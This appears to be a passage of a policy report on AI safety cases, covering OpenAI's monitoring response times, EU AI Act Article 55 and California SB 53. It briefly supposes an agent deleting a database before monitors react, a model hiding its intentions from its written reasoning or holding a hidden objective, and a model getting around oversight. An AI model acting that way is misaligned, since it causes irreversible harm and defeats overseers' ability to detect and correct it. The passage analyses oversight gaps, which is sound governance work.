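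Monitoring limits harm only if it leads to action before the harm is done. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern, and that staff should pause the activity if they cannot dismiss the alert within another 30 minutes. An agent that deletes a database in ten minutes would finish before either deadline. Monitoring also adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. A safety case that relies on monitoring must also show that the monitor would recognize misconduct, which is harder if the model leaves its intentions out of its written reasoning.

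### What EU and California law accept

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, the category for the most capable ones. Providers must evaluate these models with standardized, state-of-the-art methods, conduct and document adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. A provider can show compliance by following the Code of Practice until harmonized European standards exist, or can propose other adequate means to the European Commission. The Code calls for a report that is close to a safety case. It explains why the remaining risks are acceptable and states the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

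California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, relies more on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. In the transparency report for a new frontier model, they must summarize their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also report critical safety incidents. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it does not set a standard of proof or require an outsider to confirm the results. According to Seth and Sankarapu, an earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required a third party to determine safety, but SB 53 dropped that requirement.

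Seth and Sankarapu say that both laws accept behavioral tests plus documentation as evidence, which in their view cannot show that a model has no hidden objective. They think better access for outside verifiers could close the gap under Article 55, but that SB 53's claims about catastrophic risk presume access that verifiers currently lack. Neither law prevents a developer from submitting training records or a full safety case, but a developer can meet the main testing duties without either.

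OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework on May 28 to explain how it meets both sets of requirements. The framework covers models that OpenAI has released. It covers internal use only in some cases, for risks from a model getting around oversight. The Hugging Face attack in July came from an internal evaluation.
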